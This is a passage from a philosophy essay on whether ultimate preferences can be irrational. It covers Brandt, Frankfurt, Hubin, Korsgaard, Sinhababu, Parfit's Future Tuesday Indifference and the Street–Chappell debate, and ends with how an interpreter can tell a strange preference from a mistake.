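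### Brandt's test

The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test that does apply to ultimate desires. As Hubin explains it, a desire is irrational if it would not survive *cognitive psychotherapy*, in which a person repeatedly pictures the relevant available facts, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. For example, a person's desire to have children would fail if it disappeared when she repeatedly pictured dirty nappies, sleepless nights and endless squabbles. For Brandt, an action is *fully rational* only if the person would still do it when her thinking was as good as possible and all her desires had passed the test.

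Hubin's main counterexample is a person who loves the taste of tripe but would never want to eat it again if she vividly pictured where it comes from. She has no principle against eating stomach lining and is merely squeamish. She seems to have a reason to order tripe tonight, and the disgust she *would* feel seems to be no reason to refuse it. Similarly, your desire to spend your life with someone might not survive learning every thought that person has ever had, but this hardly gives you a reason to leave if you will never learn them.

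(The tripe case also complicates the earlier suggestion that new information changes instrumental preferences and leaves ultimate ones alone. An ultimate preference can vanish when its owner pictures something new. A preference is instrumental if it vanishes *because* she sees that it won't get her something else she wants.)

Brandt tried to exclude irrelevant facts. He counted a fact as relevant to a desire only if the fact's content affects that desire and wouldn't affect every desire in the same way. But vividly imagining Nazi atrocities might spoil someone's appetite for dinner and strengthen his desire to oppose fascism. By Brandt's standard, the atrocities would then be relevant to whether he should want dinner.

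Hubin concludes that we should ask whether a desire *should* persist once the agent knows the facts, not whether it *would*. This test works well for derived desires. An investor who wants shares only to make money should stop wanting them once she learns that they are about to crash. But an ultimate desire doesn't depend on another desire, so nothing else the agent wants determines whether it should persist. A critic who says that it shouldn't persist needs a standard from outside the agent, which a Humean can't supply.

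Brandt gave two reasons to care about his test. People mostly prefer to have desires that would pass it, and desires that would fail tend to make people worse off. He admitted that these reasons would not persuade someone who didn't care about happiness or avoiding inner conflict. So the test has authority only for people who already want something they can get by having desires that pass it.

### Desires the agent would rather not have

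A person may also object to one of her own desires. Harry Frankfurt developed this idea in 1971 as part of a theory of free will. As Sider summarises Frankfurt's terms in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, a *second-order desire* is a desire to have a certain desire, and a *second-order volition* is a desire that a certain desire be the one that moves you to act. Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug but wants the craving not to move him. Frankfurt called a creature with no second-order volitions a *wanton*.

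The addict's craving may well be ultimate, so this criticism applies to more preferences than the criticism that a preference rests on a false belief. It also comes from the addict himself, so it doesn't apply to a wanton or to an addict who is happy with his craving.

A second-order desire may also have little to do with whether the desire it concerns is a good one. In Kavka's example, a billionaire promises someone a million dollars for intending to drink a toxin that causes nausea. That person might wish he wanted to drink it, but there is nothing wrong with his dislike of nausea. And when two desires conflict, it isn't obvious which one should change. Suppose a man is ashamed of loving trashy romance novels and wishes he didn't. He could end the conflict by losing either his love of the novels or his shame. If he also wants to be rid of the shame, we can ask the same question about that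 desire.

### Whims and values

Frankfurt's addict is also a problem for Hubin's view that every basic desire gives its owner some reason to act. Hubin could say that the addict has a reason to take the drug but stronger reasons not to. He finds this answer good enough for a passing urge to step off a cliff, which conflicts with nearly everything else a person wants, but it is less convincing for a strong and persistent craving. Suppose the craving has a strength of 10 and everything against it adds up to 8. If we simply compare strengths, the addict ought to take the drug.

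In 2001 Hubin held that only the agent's *values* give her reasons. By 2003 he thought this excluded too much. One of his examples is a whim, while walking home from a formal occasion in the rain, to take off his shoes and splash through the puddles. If nothing he cares about stands in the way, the whim seems to be reason enough. It doesn't seem to need support from a value, such as spontaneity, that splashing would express. The 2001 view would also exclude the smell of fresh brownies as a source of reasons, and perhaps his brother-in-law's plan to play golf in every county in Illinois.

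He therefore proposed that values have two functions. They give reasons, and they also *screen out* any desire that conflicts with them. A screened desire counts for nothing, however strong it is. The proposals differ as follows:

| What gives an agent reasons | The unwilling addict's craving | A harmless whim | A value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every basic desire | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Values only | No | No | Yes |
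| Values, and any desire that does not conflict with them | No | Yes | Yes |

Hubin describes values only roughly. They tend to last, to remain stable when the agent reflects on them, and to explain many of her other desires. He does not equate them with second-order desires. He leaves open what counts as a conflict with a value, and what to say when one value supports a desire that another opposes.

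Hubin's proposal fits the way many people regard their own cravings, but it makes which desires give an agent reasons depend on whatever values the agent happens to have. Someone who values ruthlessness and is ashamed of his moments of pity would have no reason to act on the pity. Hubin can accept this because, by saying that someone has a reason to act, he means only that the act would serve what that person cares about. In the 2001 paper, he says he would urge people with Nazi values to act against the reasons those values give them.

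### Korsgaard's objection

These criticisms assume that people can fail to do what their own desires recommend. In 1997 Christine Korsgaard argued that Hume could not allow for this. On her reading, Hume's position is as follows:

1. A person's end is whatever he wants most.
2. What he wants most is whatever he actually pursues.
3. So whatever he does serves his end, and he can never fail to take the means to it.

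If so, the principle that people should take the means to their ends cannot guide anyone, because nothing would count as violating it. Hubin compares it to the commands of the king in *The Little Prince*, who orders his subjects to do only what they are going to do anyway, and orders the sun to set at the time given in his almanac.

*The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality* (Sinhababu 2011) discusses at length Korsgaard's example of Howard, a man in his thirties who will not live past fifty unless he has a course of injections now. He refuses because he has a horror of them. He has not miscalculated, and he agrees that a long and happy life is a greater good than avoiding the needle. He seems plainly irrational. But if his conduct shows what he wants most, he most wanted to avoid the injections, and he succeeded.

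A factual mistake would not make Howard irrational. In *The Myth of Egoism*, Korsgaard (1999) imagines someone who mistakes a glass of white vinegar for vodka and adds vermouth and olives. Her action makes sense by her own lights, and only her factual judgement needs correcting. To be truly irrational, a person must violate a principle of practical reason by her own lights. If no one ever did, "you ought to see a dentist" would only be a prediction that you would go if you knew the facts.

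This is Buchak's objection to a norm nobody can violate, applied to ends. Hubin thinks it needs a small correction, because a rule can guide someone even on an occasion when he cannot break it. In Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, the shocks were not real, so a subject who refused to press the button could not have hurt anyone by pressing it. The rule against harming innocent people still guided his refusal. The king's commands are defective because he fits them to the conduct they are supposed to govern.

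Hubin blames the behavioural interpretation of preference, which treats a preference as a tendency to act, and he thinks Humeans should give it up. Amelia, for example, regularly says things that start arguments with her mother, though she doesn't want them. Warren Quinn imagined a man who is simply disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off, and doubted that this disposition gave him any reason to do so. Hubin agrees. People are also disposed to fall asleep in department meetings, and this doesn't show that they value doing so. A desire has to involve more than a tendency to act, though Hubin doesn't say exactly what.

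### Standing strength and momentary pull

Sinhababu offers a more specific reply, which develops Hume's distinction between calm and violent passions. A desire has a *standing* strength, which a person retains even in dreamless sleep. It also has a momentary pull, which rises when she sees or vividly imagines what she wants or fears. The pull determines what she does, while the standing strength determines what it is rational for her to do. Howard's case might look like this, with invented numbers:

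| | Standing strength | Pull when he decides |
|---|---|---|
| Desire to live past fifty | 10 | 10 |
| Aversion to injections | 3 | 12 |

The needle is close and easy to picture, whereas being sixty is distant and vague. Howard refuses because his desire to avoid the needle has the stronger pull, 12 against 10. His refusal is irrational because, as a standing desire, it is the weaker of the two, 3 against 10. Most of the time the stronger standing desire also has the stronger pull, which would explain why people usually act rationally.

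Korsgaard anticipated this kind of reply. She argued that if Howard ought to follow what he "really" wants, reason must require him to do so, and this requirement goes beyond the principle of taking the means to one's ends. Sinhababu answers that Humeans already held that people should satisfy their desires, and that they need not measure desires by how strongly they motivate at a given moment. He does give up one traditional argument for the Humean view, that having a reason requires being motivated and being motivated requires a desire, because if reasons depend on what motivates a person most at the moment of action, irrationality becomes impossible again.

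Korsgaard might still ask why standing desires have any authority. Hubin's answer draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A statute is valid if officials enact it according to the basic rule of a legal system, but the basic rule is just the rule that people accept, and is itself neither valid nor invalid. Likewise, an act is rationally advisable if it serves the agent's ultimate ends, but those ends are facts about her that are neither advisable nor inadvisable. *Against All Reason* also challenges Korsgaard, arguing that a norm of taking the means to one's ends must be both reasonable to expect people to follow and possible to violate, and that no version is both.

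The Humean reply doesn't cover every case like Howard's. Suppose another man's *standing* aversion to injections has a strength of 12. He too agrees that a long life is the greater good, but he wants it less than he wants to avoid needles. His refusal is rational on Sinhababu's theory. This goes further than Hume, who said only that preferring one's acknowledged lesser good is not contrary to reason. The reply will not satisfy anyone who thinks both men are making the same mistake.

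### What the interpreter has to find out

Both men refuse the injections, so an observer can't tell from the refusal which of them is irrational. The observer needs evidence of what they want when neither option is especially vivid. Sinhababu describes a smoker who says he wants to quit and stays away from smoky places because he knows the smell would make him light up. His avoidance suggests that the desire to quit is stronger, even though he smokes whenever he is in a smoky bar. The observer can also consider how new information would change what someone does. If a man is looking for chewing gum but would stop on hearing where to find a long-lost friend, he wants to see the friend more than he wants the gum.

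The observer might offer Howard a binding appointment for injections a year from now, supposing the treatment could wait. The needle and old age would then both be distant, so the first Howard should accept and the second should refuse. The observer could also have each man picture the needle and his later life equally vividly. If the two methods give different results, there may be no single standing strength to find.

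Experiments show that people's choices depend on features of the situation that have nothing to do with their interests. Many behavioural economists respond by attributing consistent "true" preferences to people and treating choices that conflict with them as errors. Sugden objects that this assumes an inner rational agent for which there is little psychological evidence, and that it risks blaming people for the failures of the economists' theory. Hume sometimes described short-sighted choices as errors against a person's true preferences, but Sugden argues that Hume's own psychology doesn't support this.

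The objection is stronger against complete rankings than against the modest claim that a smoker wants to quit more than he wants to smoke. Sinhababu needs only enough stability to make such comparisons, and the smoker's efforts to avoid temptation are good evidence of it. But an observer who calls a choice an error assumes something about how the person decides, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's observer does when choosing a planner. He should not treat people's calm preferences as their real ones just because he approves of them. If a man is calm, well informed and content with his desires, and still prefers the end of the world to a scratched finger, a Humean has no grounds for calling the preference irrational.

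## Judging an ultimate preference by its object

Many people would say that a calm, well-informed man who prefers the end of the world to a scratched finger is making a mistake. His attitudes are consistent with one another, so he meets the demands of *structural rationality*. To call his preference irrational, we need a standard of *substantive rationality*, on which some attitudes are unreasonable in themselves.

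### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Hume's example is a poor test because satisfying the preference would kill everyone, which makes it hard to tell whether we find it irrational or just monstrous. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines someone whose odd preference harms only himself. This man cares a great deal about the quality of his future experiences, and equally about every part of his future except Tuesdays. When a Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. But he never minds the prospect of pain on a future Tuesday, so he would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday.

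Parfit rules out the usual explanations for the man's indifference. The man knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt far more and that he is the one who will suffer it. He also knows that Tuesday is just part of a conventional calendar. His indifference is simply a fact about him, and he has no other belief that would make pain on that day more acceptable.

He can also be consistent at any one time. Suppose that on Monday he gives each unit of pain a weight of 0 if it falls on a Tuesday and 1 otherwise. An operation that causes 100 units of pain on Tuesday has a weighted total of 0, and one that causes 5 units on Wednesday has a total of 5. These weights produce a complete and transitive ranking, and he follows it by choosing the Tuesday operation.

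Parfit thinks he is irrational all the same. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If one of two pains would be worse, that is a reason to prefer the other.
2. The man prefers the worse pain only because it will come on a Tuesday.
3. The fact that a pain will come on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.
4. So he prefers the worse of two pains for no reason, which is irrational.

The argument depends mostly on step 1, because having no reason for a preference is not usually a fault. Parfit borrows an example from Thomas Nagel, of someone who likes the idea of parsley on the moon and tries to smuggle some onto a rocket. Parfit calls this an excellent whim. He also denies that liking or disliking a sensation can be irrational. Some people love cold showers, and some can't bear the squeak of chalk although they don't mind very similar squeaks. The man who ignores Tuesdays is different because,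 if step 1 is true, he has a reason to avoid the agony and no opposing reason.

### Reasons that do not come from desires

A Humean will reject step 1 and say that the greater pain gives the man a reason only if he cares about it. Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, explains that this commits the Humean to a *desire-based* theory, on which all reasons for action come from what the agent wants now, or would want after thinking carefully about the facts. On *value-based* theories, such as Parfit's, our reasons to want something come from facts about the thing, such as how much an ordeal would hurt.

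A desire-based theorist can say that the man might have a reason to avoid next Tuesday's agony if it would make him miss a concert on Wednesday, or if he wished he were the sort of person who worried about Tuesdays. But neither reason concerns the agony itself. The only desire that does would be the desire to avoid it, and having a desire can't be someone's reason for having it. So the theorist can't say that the man should want to avoid the agony for its own sake.

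An obvious objection is that on Tuesday he will desperately want the pain to stop. Parfit replies that desire-based theories count only present desires. A theory could count future desires too, but it would then have to explain why a desire the man does not yet have, and does not care about satisfying, gives him a reason now. Shemmer (2020) discusses this question in *Subjectivism about future reasons or the guise of caring*. Counting future desires would also have the awkward result that a young radical who expects to turn conservative at sixty has a reason to start donating to conservative causes now.

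The theorist could instead say that the man would lose his indifference if he thought clearly, much as Brandt relied on vivid reflection. Parfit answers with a dilemma. If nobody with such a desire counts as thinking clearly, the theorist has built an unstated judgment about which desires are irrational into the definition of clear thinking. If the claim is a prediction about what clear thinkers would want, it may be false. Even if it is true, a complete theory should still determine whether the desire would be irrational in someone who had it.

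### Street's defence

Sharon Street answered Parfit in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She holds that what matters to a person depends on that person's own attitudes, and she argues that the man no longer seems obviously irrational once we imagine him in detail. Richard Chappell sets out her argument and replies to it in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009).

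If the man minds pain in the ordinary way once Tuesday arrives, his preferences change at midnight. He then does all he can to escape the agony he arranged on Monday. It is almost as if a new agent took over his body every Tuesday, and the old one were plotting against it. The case may then bother us for a moral reason, because someone is imposing suffering on a person who never agreed to it.

We could avoid this complication by supposing that he remains indifferent when Tuesday comes. Street calls such a person Indy, and imagines that a bizarre evolutionary history has given him a weekly cycle. On Tuesdays he becomes detached from pain, like a Buddhist monk detaching himself from the heat of burning coals. He feels the pain but does not suffer from it as we would, so he has a good reason to book his operations for that day.

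Chappell objects that Indy doesn't really have a preference about Tuesdays. If someone locked him in a dungeon with no calendar, he might notice that he had stopped minding pain and work out that it was Tuesday. He wants to have his pains when they won't make him suffer, and anyone might want that. Chappell therefore describes another man, whose psychology is the same all week and whose preferences are about Tuesday as such.

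| | Does he suffer from pain on Tuesdays? | Why does he choose the Tuesday operation? |
|---|---|---|
| Parfit's man | Yes, and he then wants it to stop | On other days he does not care about it |
| Indy | No | He will suffer less |
| Chappell's man | Yes, if he thinks it is another day | He does not care about suffering on Tuesdays |

To separate the last two, Chappell imagines a machine that can make its user fully experience intense suffering, if necessary by convincing them that it is Wednesday. Indy must choose between intense suffering from this machine on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, we can no longer explain his choice as a way to suffer less, and he seems as irrational as Parfit said.

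This is a good reply to the claim that the details will make the man reasonable. Street's side can still argue that anyone who would coolly choose the machine on Tuesday is so alien that our intuitions about him are worthless. When we imagine making that choice, we probably imagine feeling some dread, and he feels none. One of Chappell's readers agreed that the new case seemed irrational, but noticed that he was filling in details that the story leaves open and that careful thought might rule out, which is a reason for caution. But Chappell stipulates that the man's suffering feels just like suffering on any other day, so it is familiar to us even if he is alien. Step 1 of Parfit's argument is a claim about that suffering, so we have some basis for judging it.

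Street also has a broader argument, which Chappell discusses in *Moral Lottery* (2011). Philosophers have imagined other coherent eccentrics, such as a Caligula who aims to make people suffer and a man who lives to count blades of grass. If there are truths about what matters that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, these people are hopeless at recognising them, even though they reason flawlessly from their starting points. Street asks why we should think we are any luckier. Chappell replies that Street treats systems of values like lottery tickets. We give every ticket the same chance of winning because we know how lotteries work, but nothing similar requires us to think agony is as likely to be worth pursuing as worth avoiding.

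Chappell seems right that we needn't assign equal odds. But Caligula can say the same about his own values, so Chappell's reply will reassure only people who already trust their judgement about agony.

More recent defenders of desire-based theories mostly do not appeal to actual desires. Jurjako (2026), replying to critics of his book *Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, argues that a naturalistic outlook favours subjectivism about reasons, and that the relevant desires are idealised ones. On this view, Parfit's man has a reason to choose Wednesday if an idealised version of him would want to. But Parfit's dilemma about clear thinking applies again. Either the ideal already includes a concern for Tuesdays, or the idealised man may be as indifferent to them as the actual one.

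### Nearness, greater pain and the scratched finger

If the man's fault is drawing an arbitrary line, other people may share it. Parfit imagines someone who cares equally about everything in the next 12 months and half as much about anything later. He would choose three weeks of pain in 13 months' time over two weeks of pain in 11 months' time, because to him the three weeks count as one and a half. Another man gives generously to flood victims who live within a mile of his home, but won't help those a mile and a quarter away. He does this because he cares much less about them, not as a policy to limit his spending. Parfit thinks both patterns are irrational, since a pain is no different if it comes after 53 weeks instead of 52.

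These are crude versions of common attitudes. Most people care more about the near future than the distant future, and more about their own community than about strangers. Parfit thinks concern for one's community is not irrational, and that the *bias towards the near* is at least easier to defend than the one-year line because it weakens gradually. But the contrast isn't sharp, since someone whose concern halves over a weekend is hardly more sensible than someone whose concern halves at midnight. Parfit can accept this because he thinks irrationality comes in degrees.

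People sometimes criticise the bias towards the near because it makes us change our minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow, but also prefers two apples in 51 days to one in 50. If his attitudes stay the same, he will reverse the second preference when day 50 arrives. But a person can favour the near future without doing this. Suppose he discounts at a constant daily rate r, and two apples are worth twice as much to him as one. He takes one apple now if

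1 > 2 / (1 + r)

and he prefers one apple in 50 days to two in 51 if

1 / (1 + r)⁵⁰ > 2 / (1 + r)⁵¹

Multiplying both sides of the second inequality by (1 + r)⁵⁰ gives the first, so he never changes his mind. But he could still behave disastrously. If his concern halves with each day of delay, a pain a week away counts 1/128 as much as the same pain now, so he would accept a pain 100 times as bad in a week to avoid a small one today.

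Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, asks what a believer in self-interest could say to someone he calls Proximus, who often postpones pains although he knows this will make them worse, and does not regret this bias. Proximus is consistent, so any objection has to concern what he prefers. The best objection is that a pain does not hurt less because it is further off. But Proximus can answer that a pain does not hurt less because it is someone else's either. A critic who gives special weight to his own pain therefore can't use this objection unless he accepts that it also applies to him.

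Most of us think that it can matter when suffering happens. Parfit imagines a patient who wakes up in hospital. Either he had a ten-hour operation yesterday without anaesthetic, and a drug has made him forget it, or he will have a one-hour operation later today. Most people in his position would hope that they had already had the ten-hour operation. Our inability to change the past doesn't fully explain this, because a prisoner who knows that his captors will torture him this afternoon, and that he can't prevent it, does not feel as he would if it were already over. These reactions give Proximus some support against a critic who might say it is obvious that it matters who suffers but not when. They give less support to the man who ignores Tuesdays, because whether a day is a Tuesday has nothing to do with how near it is or whether it is past.

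A preference for one's own greater pain often has an innocent explanation. A person may regard the pain as penance, or hope that it will make him tougher or wiser. Parfit sets these explanations aside and imagines someone who simply wants sensations that he will intensely dislike at the time. This may be the clearest candidate for an irrational preference, because there isn't even a bad reason for it.

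Hume's example of a man who prefers the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger is a less clear case of irrationality. Parfit says that someone with no concern for other people may be deplorable without being irrational. If so, the best ground for calling Hume's man irrational is that he would also destroy himself, and everything he enjoys, to avoid a scratch. If he could survive the end of the world in comfort, it would be much easier to defend calling him wicked than calling him irrational.

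### What the word "irrational" adds

We can criticise a preference in several ways. In this table, "unhealthy" means that acting on the preference tends to make the person worse off, and the irrationality column follows Parfit's remarks.

| Preference | Irrational | Immoral | Unhealthy | Strange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday | Yes | Not obviously | Yes | Yes |
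| Great pain for its own sake | Yes | Not obviously | Yes | Yes |
| A worse pain later over a milder one soon | Disputed | No | Yes | No |
| The end of the world over a scratched finger | Arguably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One's own comfort over any stranger's life | Perhaps not | Yes | Not always | No |
| Parsley on the moon | No | No | No | Yes |

A Humean can use the last three columns freely. Hubin allows that desires can be "crazy", though he thinks they still give their owners reasons to act. So the dispute is whether Parfit's man has any reason to book the Tuesday operation. Suppose an adviser has described the pain to him vividly and he is unmoved. A Humean adviser should tell him that Tuesday suits his ends best, if nothing else he now wants counts against it, while an adviser who agrees with Parfit should tell him that he has no reason to choose Tuesday.

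Parfit says that if Humeans agreed that some desires provide no good reasons, it would hardly matter whether they called those desires irrational. He uses "irrational" to mean "open to rational criticism", and holds that the more open to criticism a desire is, the weaker the reason it gives. Even a wholly irrational desire can give a reason indirectly. Someone with claustrophobia who knows that a small room is safe still has a reason to leave, because he hates being in it.

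### The parallel with belief

Realists about reasons, such as Parfit, think there are truths about what we should want that don't depend on what we do want. They rely heavily on how obvious some of these truths seem. Farnam Street's *Does Anything Matter* reports that Parfit thought we can see that we have a reason to avoid future agony, just as we can see that 1 + 1 = 2. This intuition is about as strong as any. But evolution would probably have made us care strongly about future injuries even if there were no such truth, so the intuition's strength is not decisive evidence for it.

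Comparing desires with beliefs gives realists a better argument. A man who, like the emerald dealer discussed earlier, has seen only green emeralds might still expect every emerald found on a future Tuesday to be blue. If he began by thinking it very likely that emeralds found on Tuesdays would be blue from now on, his probabilities can be coherent, and he can have revised them correctly after each discovery. He still seems unreasonable. Anyone who agrees accepts that beliefs must meet a standard beyond coherence, and the realist can ask why desires should be exempt.

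Humeans often answer that beliefs and desires have different *directions of fit*, since only a belief is at fault when it doesn't match the world. But this doesn't explain what is wrong with the man who expects blue emeralds. He is at fault because he responds badly to his evidence, even if he turns out to be right next Tuesday by a fluke.

The Humean can add that evidence matters because following it tends to lead us to the truth, and that desires have no similar goal. The realist will say that desires do have such a goal, since we should want what is worth wanting. The Humean denies this, so the parallel doesn't prove that desires can be irrational. But it does weaken Street's broader argument, because if the existence of coherent eccentrics made it doubtful that anything is worth wanting independently of our attitudes, the man with the emeralds should make us equally doubtful about evidence.

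Humeans also argue that a reason must be able to move the person who has it, and that nothing we could tell Parfit's man would move him. Parfit replies by distinguishing the reasons people have from the reasons that motivate them. If you jump from a hotel into a canal without noticing that it is frozen, you have a reason not to jump, although it cannot influence you. But that reason has no effect because you don't know about the ice, whereas Parfit's man knows all the facts. The realist has to say that he fails to appreciate the reason these facts give him, much as the other man fails to appreciate his evidence.

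Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, raises a different worry about motivation. He argues that knowing mind-independent truths about what we ought to do would not settle what to do. Parfit's man might admit that he ought to choose Wednesday and still ask whether to do it. If Clarke-Doane is right, realism is less useful in practice than its defenders hope, but it could still be true.

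The argument from disagreement is weaker here than in ethics generally. Hardly anyone would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday, though people disagree about whether someone who did would be *irrational*. They disagree much more about Proximus. So disagreement is a stronger objection to a long list of irrational preferences than to a very short one.

Finally, Humeans point out that if two people disagree about whether a line is arbitrary, no experiment or proof will show who is right. This is a serious drawback, but if Broome and Gustafsson are right about outcomes, tests of consistency have it too. The case for calling a preference irrational is fairly strong when the preference is for pointless agony, but weak for most other preferences that people find odd.

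### A strange preference or a mistake

Suppose a hospital clerk sees that a patient has chosen an agonising operation on Tuesday over a mild one on Wednesday. The patient may be indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, like the man Parfit imagined, or he may have misread the form. Both explanations fit the choice equally well, but people often misread forms, and nobody has ever met a person with that indifference. If one patient in 1,000 makes this mistake and one in 10 million is indifferent to future Tuesdays, a mistake is 10,000 times as likely.

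The clerk can explain the options again. If the patient changes his booking, he had made a mistake. If he doesn't, a mistake becomes less likely, but perhaps one mistaken patient in 1,000 would still misunderstand, which would leave a mistake ten times as likely as the strange preference. The clerk should also look for ordinary reasons, such as a better surgeon on Tuesdays or a wish to do penance. She could offer to swap the days, so that the mild operation is on Tuesday and the agonising one on Wednesday. Someone doing penance will move to Wednesday, while someone who wants the better surgeon and someone who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays will both stay with Tuesday. To tell these two apart, she can ask the patient on Monday whether he would like a free painkiller for the next day. If he says it makes no difference, and then begs for it on Tuesday, he is behaving as Parfit described.

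The principle of charity can mislead an interpreter here. If she tries to make the patient as rational as possible and believes that no ultimate preference is irrational, she should conclude that he is indifferent to Tuesdays, because he has then made no error. Lewis's version of charity avoids this by favouring desires that resemble our own. Parfit's view also avoids it, because it counts indifference to Tuesdays as a more serious error than misreading a form. But an interpreter who agrees with Parfit might think the preference too irrational for anyone to have, and so keep explaining the form to a patient who already understands it.
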